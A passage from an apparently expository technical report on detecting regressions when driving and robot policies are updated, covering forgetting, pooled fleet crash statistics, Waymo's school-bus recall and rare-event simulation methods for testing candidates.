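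Some results are much more favourable to retraining. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested two large models on four sets of simulated tasks. With a fifth of the earlier data available for replay, one of them, Pi0, improved slightly on old tasks on average as it learned new ones, and gained 6.8 percentage points on one set. Smaller networks trained from scratch lost 13 to 25 points with the same amount of replay. Size and earlier training alone did not prevent forgetting. Without replay, Pi0 lost about 70 points on one set and 56 on another. A little retraining quickly restored many of the lost skills, so the network had kept much of the relevant knowledge, but robots that had already received the update would perform worse until they were retrained.

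Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated benchmarks like this one understate forgetting, because the tasks resemble each other and the models may have seen them before. They make the same criticism of *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), which by their account overcame forgetting without replay by combining large pretrained models, small added modules and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But some of the strongest counter-evidence comes from their own robots. On all five two-arm tasks, the model with replay outscored the separate models, by 3 to 20 points. This shows that tasks can help each other, although separate models are easier to beat than a single policy that already performs all five tasks well.

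### What the training methods cannot guarantee

Replay includes old situations in training. In the braking example, adding dry roads to the data would lead to weights of 5 and 4, which are right for both surfaces. But training minimises average error, so errors on some stored examples can rise if errors on others fall enough to compensate. It also places no limit on errors in situations that were not stored. Li and colleagues tested the effect on such situations by excluding high-speed driving from training. Diffusion Planner with replay showed very little forgetting on the groups it trained on, but its open-loop error at high speed rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. More than half of that increase came with the first update, before replay had started.

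The amount of replay also needs careful adjustment. Zhu and colleagues found that storing 2% of the demonstrations prevented any average loss, while storing 0.2% led to a loss of about nine points. Using stored examples in only 5% of training batches led to a loss of 21 points. *Actions as Language* (2025) notes that finding a good mixture of robot data and general data takes many training runs and tests on real robots. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that robot training reduced one model's score on a visual-understanding test from 88.87% to 0.04%, and that even an equal mixture of robot data and general questions about images did not prevent the loss. The test asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score far more than 0.04%. The model had probably stopped giving answers in the required form.

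Adapters leave the original weights unchanged, but they add to the network's calculations in every situation, so freezing those weights does not confine the update's effects. In ContinualDrive, the damaging "stationary" update increased open-loop error in the other groups by about twice as much with adapters as with retraining every weight. Gradient projection is more selective. In the braking example, it would leave w₁ unchanged and raise w₂ by 2, which corrects braking on wet roads without affecting it on dry ones. In a large network, it can protect only the patterns it has recorded, and the optimiser can partly undo that protection by rescaling the step afterwards. In one run that Li and colleagues traced, about 10% of one part of the update got past the projection this way.

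Using separate adapters for separate tasks offers a firmer guarantee. *SEES* (2026) describes a robot system that keeps one set of adapters for each family of tasks. Updating one set cannot change the outputs for another family, provided that the shared network stays frozen and the system sends each task to the right adapters. This works better for a robot that receives distinct instructions than for a car, which may meet a school bus, a junction and a wet road at the same moment.

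Retraining can still make a policy worse at some tasks within a family. SEES tests four versions from each round of training, with 25 attempts per selected task, and keeps the best one if its average success rate is higher than the old policy's. If training had changed nothing, all five policies would be equally likely to come first, so one of the four new versions would appear better about 80% of the time, ignoring ties. A new version can also raise the average while getting worse at one task. The system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) instead checks each skill that earlier updates added, and returns to the old policy if the candidate fails. It checks skills separately from whole tasks because the robot's backup methods can complete a task after the new policy has failed at its part.

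### When the test software changes

Developers also retrain and adjust the tools they use for testing. One such tool is a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop and can act as a simulator. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined how changing the testing code can alter a world model's results while its weights stay the same. They gave V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, 506 pairs of videos, each pair showing one physically possible event and one impossible event. The test software scored each pair under four settings for how much video the model received, and the researchers recorded how many of the four verdicts were correct.

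Correcting a fault in the scoring code raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but it changed the results of 11 pairs, five for the worse and six for the better. A second, deliberate change to the scoring raised accuracy to 51.1% and changed 214 results, 114 of them for the worse. The number of pairs with a correct majority verdict fell from 228 to 226, but accuracy rose because more pairs split two against two and the calculation left those out. A check that compared only majority verdicts would have missed 43 of the regressions. However, V-JEPA 2 performed close to chance on this test, so its verdicts may have been unusually easy to change.

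Changes like these can also affect the choice between two policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) used several world models to compare robot policies that were also tested on a real robot. Cutting the number of steps used to generate each prediction from ten to two made some of the world models rank the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real result. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) corrected the software that decides whether a simulated robot has succeeded, then rescored the same recorded attempts. Verdicts changed on all three benchmarks and for nearly every policy, and some policies gained more than others. If a developer tests the candidate with new software and compares it with the current version's old scores, the difference may come entirely from the software, so the developer has to run both versions through the same test.

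## What can fleet records show when the software keeps changing?

Records from cars in service avoid some of the weaknesses of a test set, because they come from encounters with real road users in the places where the cars operate. A large fleet also collects these records quickly. But most published records cover a whole driverless car programme over several years, during which the operator replaced the software many times.

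### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The largest published record is Waymo's. Kusano and colleagues found that over its first 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had. They later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* puts that reduction at 96%, and the reduction in suspected serious injuries at 85%.

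Waymo publishes newer results on its website, using the same peer-reviewed methods. The table shows its results for 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. The crash counts and intervals are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages, assuming the human rate is exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction, with 95% interval |
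|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 156 | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 66 | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% (77% to 86%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% (83% to 99%) |

Waymo calculates the human rates from police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73%. The human rates exclude freeways, and Waymo could not adjust them for the time of day, although crashes are usually more frequent late at night.

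Insurance claims show a similar result. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports reductions of 88% in property damage claims and 92% in bodily injury claims, compared with all drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have more safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

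### From the programme to a single release

These results are good evidence that Waymo's programme has been safer than human drivers on the streets where it operates, but very little evidence that the latest release is no worse than the one before it. A release could be much worse than its predecessor and still be safer than human drivers. If a release doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes to 1.42 per million miles, that rate would still be 64% below the human rate.

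An increase in one kind of crash would be even harder to see. Up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 340 expected of human drivers. With three times as many such crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes would have been 79% instead of 82%.

Waymo's tables divide the results by city, outcome and crash type, but not by software version. Operators also have to report crashes to NHTSA. They must give the driving system's version on the form the agency introduced in 2021, but they can ask NHTSA to keep it confidential, so outside researchers cannot count on learning which version was driving. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo during an investigation of its vehicles' behaviour around school buses, requires the version in use at each incident, "at a level of specificity to capture software and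 hardware updates", and the number of any related crash report.

An outsider can estimate the crash rate of somewhat more recent software by subtracting one edition of Waymo's figures from the next. By the end of June 2026 the total had passed 270 million miles, and Waymo reported 841 fewer injury crashes than expected of human drivers, again a reduction of 82%. Subtracting the March figures leaves between 22 and 35 injury crashes in about 50 million miles, or 0.4 to 0.7 per million, a wide range because Waymo rounds the percentage. This suggests that the rate did not rise in the spring, but three months may include several releases. The release that caused the school-bus fault, for example, was in wide use for only about two months.

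### How pooling hides a bad version

Suppose the old version of a policy drives nine million miles, averaging one failure per million, and the new version drives one million miles, averaging three failures per million. We would expect 12 failures in 10 million miles, or 1.2 per million. This pooled rate is only 20% higher than the old version's, although the new version fails three times as often. If human drivers fail four times per million miles, the operator can correctly report that its fleet has had 70% fewer failures per mile than human drivers, but the version now on the road has only 25% fewer.

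Like the refitted growth model, the pooled rate responds slowly. The new version would have to drive nine million miles, as many as the old one, before the pooled rate reached 2 per million miles. The 95% interval for the pooled rate, 0.6 to 2.1, excludes the new version's true rate, and a longer record for the old version would only narrow the interval.

The school-bus release made up a similar share of Waymo's record. Nine weeks at the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported comes to about 18 million miles, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025. An average over that record would have given the faulty release a weight of roughly one tenth.

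Analyzing the versions separately removes this bias but leaves little data on the new one. In the invented example, the 95% interval for the new version's rate is 0.6 to 8.8 failures per million miles. If the two versions were equally safe, the new version would have at least three of the 12 failures about 11% of the time, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the new version is less safe.

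A version-level model offers a compromise. It gives each version its own failure rate but assumes that all the rates come from a common distribution, so the history of earlier versions supplements the sparse data on the latest one. Suppose the rates of earlier versions averaged one failure per million miles, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a model that uses a gamma distribution, this history has the same weight as four failures in four million miles. Adding the new version's three failures in one million miles gives an estimate of

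(4 + 3)/(4 + 1) = 1.4 failures per million miles.

The 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.6, so it also excludes the true rate of 3. The history is useful for judging an ordinary release, but it makes an exceptionally bad one look better than it is. An analyst can choose a distribution that allows for occasional very bad versions, but then has to estimate how often they occur, and the history may contain none.

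### When the cars start driving somewhere else

A comparison that correctly separates the versions can still mislead if the new version drives on different roads from the old one. In the invented example below, the update raises the failure rate by 20% both in cities and on freeways, and the operator moves much of its service onto freeways at the same time.

| Version | Failures per million city miles | Failures per million freeway miles | Freeway share of miles | Failures per million miles overall |
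|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2.0 | 0.5 | 20% | 1.70 |
| New | 2.4 | 0.6 | 60% | 1.32 |

The overall failure rate falls by 22%, even though the new version is worse on both kinds of road, because the new version drives a larger share of its miles on freeways, which have far fewer failures per mile. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Stratification corrects for this. The analyst calculates a rate for each kind of road, then combines the rates using the same shares of driving for both versions. If freeways make up 20% of miles, the old version's overall rate is 1.70 and the new version's is 2.04. If they make up 60%, the rates are 1.10 and 1.32. The new version's rate is 20% higher in both cases. When an update helps on some roads and harms on others, the result depends on the shares chosen. The analyst should therefore use the shares the operator expects in the coming months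 and also report the rate for each kind of road.

Where a fleet drives can affect how its safety compares with that of human drivers. Up to March 2026, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers ranged from 62% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. If Waymo had driven 20 million of its Los Angeles miles in San Francisco instead, at the same crash rates in each city, its overall reduction would have been 84% instead of 82%, which a reader might have mistaken for an improvement in the software.

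The mix of crashes can mislead in a similar way. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, without using mileage, so it can include every company that reports crashes but can't show crash rates. In Waymo's figures up to March 2026, rear-end collisions make up 47% of its injury crashes, compared with 16% of those expected of human drivers. Yet Waymo's cars have 48% fewer of these collisions per mile than expected of human drivers. Their share is larger only because the reduction in other kinds of crash is greater.

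With several cities, road types and versions, many combinations contain few failures or none. Waymo's three serious-injury crashes, for example, cannot be usefully divided among five cities and a long series of releases. Analysts often handle this with Poisson regression, in which

expected failures = miles × e^(a + b).

The value of a depends on the kind of road and b on the version. In the example above, b is zero for the old version and ln 1.2, or about 0.18, for the new one. The model estimates one effect per version from all the roads together, so it does not need many failures on every kind of road. But it assumes that an update changes the failure rate by the same proportion everywhere. If the update makes the car worse only around school buses, the model spreads the deterioration over all driving. The analyst can instead estimate the version's effect separately in each scenario group,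 but then each group needs enough failures for its own comparison.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply stratification to a single component, such as the network that detects pedestrians. Conditions such as rain, wind and time of day define a set of situations, and the method keeps a separate count of successes and failures for each. If the car is 70% sure that it is raining, a failure adds 0.7 to the count for rain and 0.3 to the count for dry weather. The method also calculates how much uncertainty remains in each situation. For a simple record of successes and failures, this is usually 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of observations, so it is 17% after ten observations and 0.2% after a thousand. An engineer can then see if, for example, there is hardly any evidence about a detector on wet nights. Herd and colleagues assume that the failure rate within a situation stays roughly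 constant. After an update, the engineer would need to start new counts or justify keeping the old ones.

### Missing and mislabelled records

All these methods depend on knowing which version was driving. Suppose two versions drive the same distance, one with one failure per million miles and the other with three, but the records assign a fifth of each version's miles and failures to the other. The apparent rates are then 1.4 and 2.6 per million miles, so the threefold difference appears to be less than twofold. Random labelling errors like these make the versions look more alike, so an update that is less safe is more likely to pass.

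Release dates often cause such errors, because an operator rarely updates every car on the same day. Waymo dates the school-bus release to 20 August 2025 but did not deploy it widely until mid-September. An analyst who assigned every mile after 20 August to that release would include almost four weeks in which most cars ran older software. If the older software never made the school-bus mistake, the release's calculated failure rate would be nearly a third too low.

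The same problem affects incidents after the repair. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that officials in Austin complained of five violations after Waymo assured them on 5 November that it had updated the software. But Waymo only began installing the repair that day and finished on 17 November. Without knowing which version each car was running, nobody can tell whether the old or the new software failed in these five incidents.

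Records can also contain too little detail about each failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that checks the car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. In their example, a detailed log of 50,000 decisions shows two failures of each kind, whereas a coarser log would record four failures without distinguishing between them. If an update resulted in four missed dangers and no unnecessary interventions, the coarser log would look the same.

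Salako and Muhammad suggest recording the software version, the driving conditions and the sensor data for every decision where this is practical. Some decisions are hard to classify even with a complete log. If the monitor makes the car brake and there is no crash, the recording doesn't show whether the car would have crashed without braking. An engineer has to simulate the alternative, and the failure count then depends partly on the simulation.

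### The school-bus recall

The school-bus fault shows how hard these problems are to resolve. The first event that Waymo traced to the August release was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. NHTSA's investigation began with a news report of an incident in Atlanta on the same date. A Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off.

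When NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October, it had one incident on file but thought others were likely, given how far the fleet had driven. Waymo's engineers found the cause the same month, while investigating an increase in the rate at which cars passed stopped buses. On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to install a repair outside the normal release schedule. The update also contained other changes to the cars' behaviour around school buses, so a later comparison could not isolate the repair's effect.

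The Austin school district was meanwhile collecting its own evidence from cameras on its buses. A week after Waymo finished the installation, NHTSA emailed the company about 19 incidents the district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). NHTSA asked whether Waymo had fixed the software and whether it would stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, after a review that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. It filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the repair.

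Incidents continued, and by 23 January 2026, when NTSB opened its own investigation, Austin had documented 23 (Education Week, 2026). At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause from the recalled fault. On 12 January, a remote assistant gave the car wrong information.

NHTSA opened a recall query into the remedy on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency wrote that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. It has not concluded that the repair failed and will examine what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the public version of the document lists eight traffic citations from Austin but keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

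### Did the failure rate fall?

The later incidents show that the update did not stop the cars from passing school buses. Whether it made this less frequent is a separate question, because the number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = encounters with stopped buses × failure rate per encounter × share of failures that someone records.

Encounters probably increased a great deal. Vehicles running the faulty release drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November 2025. Waymo later reported driving more than four million miles a week, and its published totals suggest that the fleet drove about 190 million miles between the repair and the recall query. If about half of NHTSA's incidents had happened in each period, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 90%. If three-quarters had happened after the repair, the rate would have fallen by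 about 72%, and if 91% had, it would not have changed. "A majority" is consistent with any of these, so the public statement does not show whether the rate fell, or by how much.

This calculation is approximate. It assumes that all the earlier incidents happened under the faulty release and that the recalled cars kept the same share of the fleet's driving. It also counts miles driven during the summer holidays. Excluding about 11 weeks of holiday driving lowers the break-even share from 91% to 89%.

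Incidents in Austin appear to have become less frequent. The district had documented 19 in the first three months of the school year and four more by late January. The later period included about six weeks of school, in which the earlier pace would have produced about nine incidents. The difference could be due to chance, and the counts do not account for how many buses the cars met.

At least 14 of Austin's 23 incidents happened before Waymo began installing the repair, so NHTSA must have based its "majority" on later incidents or on incidents missing from Austin's list. In its December letter, NHTSA had asked Waymo for internal field reports as well as complaints and citations. This broader search makes NHTSA's count more complete but harder to compare with the earlier local counts.

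Reporting effort could have changed the result in either direction. Districts and journalists had more reason to look for Waymo cars once the problem was public. Suppose that before a repair, cars meet 100,000 stopped buses and fail five times per 10,000 encounters. If people record 20% of those failures, there are ten recorded incidents. After the repair, the cars meet 800,000 stopped buses and fail once per 10,000 encounters, but people record 60% of the failures, which gives 48 recorded incidents. More than four-fifths of the recorded incidents would then come after the repair, even though it reduced the failure rate by 80%.

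Recording can also become less complete. This is another reason, besides the school holidays, to be cautious about Waymo's months without a citation. A citation requires someone to notice the violation and the police to act on it. In the NTSB case, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and School Bus Fleet reports that Austin recorded thousands of violations that school year, mostly by human drivers. Citations against one company could fall because its cars improved or because officials changed how they handled the recordings.

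Incident counts across the industry have the same weakness. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that reported incidents involving driverless cars rose slightly over time while the rate per million miles fell, but neither trend was statistically significant. The rate was also unreliable because the incidents came from several jurisdictions and the mileage came only from California.

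To find out whether the repair worked, NHTSA would need the number of stopped-bus encounters and failures for each software version, using the same method to find failures in every version. In its letter, the agency asked for the version involved in each incident, but only for the total number of encounters for each vehicle. Since a vehicle may have run many versions, Waymo could answer both requests fully without giving the agency a failure rate for any release. Waymo could probably calculate these rates from its recordings by applying the same detection software to every encounter. A useful comparison would also include the last release before August 2025, because the repaired software could be better than the faulty release and still worse than the release that the faulty one replaced.

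### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Two other recalls in 2026 concerned failures that Waymo found in service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow down for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road but still drive into the water. The affected software dates from March 2022 to April 2026. Comparing each release with the previous one might never have revealed this fault, because each would have been no worse than the last.

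Waymo had not finished a permanent repair when it filed the recall. As interim measures, it restricted driving in bad weather and changed its maps, and every affected car had these measures by 20 April (NHTSA, 2026). Like leaving the freeways, they change the operational profile without repairing the software.

The construction-zone recall followed at least 13 cases in five weeks of cars entering closed zones, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The first was in Phoenix in early April, when a car entered a ramp despite a sign closing it. Waymo restricted freeway driving, but cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered active construction lanes in May. Waymo's crash comparison would not have revealed this problem, since it covers only surface streets and counts a car in a closed lane only if the car hits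 something.

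## Can simulation and recorded data test the candidate before it operates?

Fleet records cover only versions already on the road. A developer can test a candidate before release by running it on recordings of earlier drives or in a simulator. These tests endanger nobody and can repeat a rare situation thousands of times, but they are useful only if failures in the test correspond to failures on the road.

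### Replaying recorded drives

The simplest method is open-loop testing, which compares the candidate's outputs with a recorded drive. It suits faults such as Waymo's school-bus regression. If the older software waited for a school bus in the recording and the candidate planned a path past it, the difference would show immediately, and the developer could check every recorded encounter for it.

Open-loop testing cannot show what would have happened next, because the recording continues with the old version driving. The recordings also cover only situations that the old version got into. If the old version always slowed down early for pedestrian crossings, no recording shows the car arriving at a crossing fast, but a candidate that brakes later may often do so. The more an update changes how the car drives, the less the old recordings cover the situations the candidate will meet.

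Closed-loop testing lets the candidate's actions change what happens next, so the simulator has to generate the view from the car's new position and the reactions of other road users, which the recording lacks. Some simulators keep the other road users on their recorded paths. Suppose a candidate drives one metre per second slower than the old version did, and the recording includes a car following 15 metres behind. After 15 seconds the recorded car runs into the candidate, although a real driver would have slowed down. The opposite error also occurs, because a recorded driver who gave way to the old version will give way again even if the candidate cuts in dangerously. More elaborate simulators give other vehicles their own driving policies, and some use neural networks to render camera images from positions where the real car never was, but any of these added models can be wrong.

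*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the nuPlan recordings to measure how well open-loop results predict closed-loop results with reacting traffic. The correlation was 0.79 for the car's average distance from the recorded path near long vehicles, but 0.43 for how often the car came within a second of a collision at intersections. In the second case, the open-loop results explained less than a fifth of the variation. Open-loop error was also a poor guide to driving in ContinualDrive. Open-loop results can still reduce the number of closed-loop runs needed. Near long vehicles, 350 closed-loop runs combined with open-loop results gave the same precision as 715 closed-loop runs alone.

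### What it costs to simulate a rare failure

The most direct way to estimate a failure rate in simulation is plain sampling, also known as Monte Carlo. The developer draws situations at random from a model of ordinary traffic, runs the candidate in each one and counts the failures. If the candidate fails with probability p per run, the standard error after N runs, as a fraction of p, is about

1/√(Np).

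For a failure probability of one in 100,000, a standard error of 10% therefore takes ten million runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for the excess. Each failure counts with a weight equal to the situation's probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability under the sampler. Suppose another car cuts in very closely in one of every 10,000 ordinary runs, and the candidate crashes in a tenth of those runs and in no others. The true crash probability is one in 100,000. If the sampler puts a close cut-in into half of all runs, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A thousand runs then produce about 50 crashes, and the estimate is

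50 × 0.0002/1,000 = 1 in 100,000.

Its standard error is about 14%, which plain sampling would need more than five million runs to match.

In practice, nobody knows beforehand which situations are dangerous, so the sampler has to learn them. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes how this was done for a test car and five other vehicles on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of a Californian motorway. The drivers of the other five were trained to imitate recorded traffic. The cross-entropy method then simulated a batch of situations, picked out the most dangerous, shifted the sampler towards them and repeated. The finished sampler tended to box in the test car and increased the speed of the vehicles behind it by 20%.

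O'Kelly and colleagues report that this produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events per run as plain sampling. The gain in precision was smaller in their clearest check, which used 1.3 million plain runs as a reference. For the rarest event, the reference rate was 12.4 ± 3.1 per million runs (± one standard error). With 100,000 runs each, the learned sampler gave 19.8 ± 8.9 and plain sampling gave 20 ± 14. But learning the sampler had taken a further 500,000 runs. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5, half that of the learned sampler. For a second policy, which drove from camera images, learning took only 20,000 runs, and the method was more precise than plain sampling for the rarest events even with those runs included.

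Splitting, also called subset simulation, breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. The developer simulates 1,000 ordinary situations, keeps the 100 most dangerous and makes small random changes to them until there are 1,000 situations at least that dangerous. Repeating this moves the whole set closer to failure. If each step keeps a tenth of the runs, five steps reach a probability of

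0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000.

This takes about 5,000 runs. If the runs at each step were independent, the standard error would be about 21%, and plain sampling would need more than two million runs to match it. A failure ten times rarer requires only one more step. *SCARCE* (2026) states that the number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of failure, instead of with 1/p itself.

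The runs are not independent, because each situation is a modified copy of an earlier one. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that when there are several kinds of failure, the copies can stay near one kind and make the estimate inaccurate. For example, if the 100 most dangerous situations are all cut-ins, the later steps may never reach a failure at wet junctions. Like extreme value methods, splitting also needs a measure of danger that rises steadily before a failure, and there may be no such measure when a school bus is misread. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already use similar techniques, but that the number of variables in a traffic scenario is a major limitation.

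### Stress-testing a commercial truck

A developer who wants to find failures instead of measuring their rate can use adaptive stress testing. This method uses reinforcement learning to train a second program to disturb the vehicle until it crashes, and the program scores higher for more plausible disturbances. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried this on the planner of an automated truck from Torc Robotics in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. In each run, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the program added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

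Plain sampling of these errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, while a simple driving model often used in research crashed in 40% of its runs. After 1,000 training runs, stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. Warner and colleagues also tried a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate varied examples, which caused nine collisions in 300 runs. These collisions were more varied and came from more plausible errors, whereas stress testing tended to find the same pattern of failure repeatedly. The truck could not have avoided four of the nine by braking, and Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner.

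None of these percentages is a failure rate for the truck, because the programs chose the errors to cause crashes. Plain sampling shows only that the collision probability in this scenario is below about 0.15% under the assumed errors, by the 3/n rule. To estimate a rate from the discovered failures, the developer would need to weight them correctly and know that no important kind was missing. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) likewise notes that a search can succeed by finding one kind of failure, but an efficient estimate often needs a sampler that covers several.

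Warner and colleagues also assumed the position errors instead of measuring the truck's sensors. They chose errors meant to be as large as a safety specification would allow, and argued that a sensor within the specification should be at least as safe. That argument covers position errors that vary independently from moment to moment, but not an error that persists for several seconds or a vehicle that the perception software misses completely.

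The discovered failures make useful regression tests for an update. Warner and colleagues' trained program caused a collision in all 200 runs when they moved the cut-in five metres closer or farther away, so its disturbances were not specific to a single scenario. Running the same program against a candidate could quickly show whether the old weakness remains, but it could not rule out new ones.

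### Reusing a sampler tuned to the old version

Because a good sampler takes many runs to learn, a developer has a strong incentive to keep it for the next version. Suppose an update removes the old failures but creates a new kind, with a true probability of one in 100,000. The old sampler concentrates on the old danger and produces the new failure only once in a million runs. After 10,000 runs, the chance of having seen the new failure is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the estimated failure rate and its calculated standard error are both zero. Plain sampling would have had about a 10% chance of finding the failure in the same number of runs.

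If the new failure does appear once, the estimate is too high instead. The failure is ten times as likely in ordinary traffic as under the sampler, so it gets a weight of 10, and the estimated failure rate is 10/10,000, or one in 1,000. That is 100 times the true rate. Over many repetitions of the test, the estimates would average out to the correct rate, so the method is statistically unbiased, but the developer runs the test only once.

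The estimate is even more misleading after a partial repair. If the update leaves old failures with a probability of one in a million, the sampler will measure them accurately and the estimate will settle near that figure with a small standard error, but the true rate is 11 times higher. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn about underestimates of this kind, which the standard checks do not detect.

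A developer can cap the weights at 2 by drawing half the runs from ordinary traffic, because the combined sampler then draws every situation at least half as often as it occurs in ordinary traffic. But only 5,000 of the 10,000 runs are ordinary, so the chance of finding the new failure is still just 5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 600,000 runs in total.

If the largest possible weight is known, the runs can still give a valid bound. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the sampler's own failure probability is below 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If no weight exceeds 2, the candidate's failure probability in ordinary traffic is below twice that, or 6 in 10,000. This bound is far weaker than the estimate of zero, but the runs justify it. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees that hold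 for a limited number of runs.

Arief and colleagues instead train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, then estimate the probability of that region, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The classifier misses no failures as long as danger is monotonic, meaning that if a situation causes a failure, any situation more extreme in every respect also does. A learned policy may break this condition, for example by braking hard for a very close cut-in but ignoring one slightly farther away.

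The safest course is to start a new search for the candidate's failures from ordinary traffic. This takes a lot of computation for a good candidate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that learning a sampler requires many examples of failure, and a safer candidate provides fewer of them.

### Estimating the candidate from the old version's actions

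Off-policy evaluation tries to avoid a simulator altogether by estimating how a new policy would perform from data collected under another. It uses the same weighting as importance sampling. If the old policy chose the recorded action with probability 0.5 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.55, the ratio is 1.1. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the ratios at every step:

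weight = (new probability/old probability at step 1) × … × (new probability/old probability at step T).

A policy that acts ten times a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds. If the ratio is 1.1 at each step, the recording's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. It counts as much as 13,800 recordings with a weight of 1, so a single accident in it could determine the whole estimate. If the ratio is 0.9 at each step, the weight is about 0.00003 and the recording hardly counts.

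The estimate loses more precision the more the two policies differ. By a common rule of thumb, the average squared weight is the number of recordings needed to provide as much information as one drive by the new policy. If the ratio at each step is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9, that number over 100 steps is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, which is tolerable. If the ratio is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, the number is 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about five billion.

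Rare-event simulators have the same difficulty when they change traffic at every step. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) say that existing importance sampling methods do not scale to long sequences of decisions, and propose a sampler that chooses each disturbance according to the current situation (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) instead let traffic behave naturally except at selected moments, when they introduce dangerous manoeuvres (*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*). With this approach, if only three of the 100 steps change, only three ratios differ from 1.

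Off-policy evaluation offers no such choice, because the update determines where the two policies differ. It also requires the old policy to have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Many driving planners always choose the same action in the same situation. If the candidate chooses a different one, the old recordings contain no information about what would follow, however they are weighted.

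One alternative is to fit a model of the environment to the recordings and run the new policy in that model. This is also simulation, and it has the same gaps in the data. Doubly robust methods use the model for the main estimate and the weighted recordings to correct it. A good model reduces the variance, but the correction can still depend on a few very large weights.

In 2015 Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed using these estimates to decide whether to accept a new policy. Their method splits the old data in two, using the first part to choose a new policy and the second to compute a lower confidence bound on its average score. It accepts the new policy only if that bound is above the required score, such as the old policy's, and otherwise keeps the old one. With a 5% error limit, it will accept a worse policy at most 5% of the time if the bound is valid. When weights are large, the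 bound is so low that the method usually keeps the old policy.

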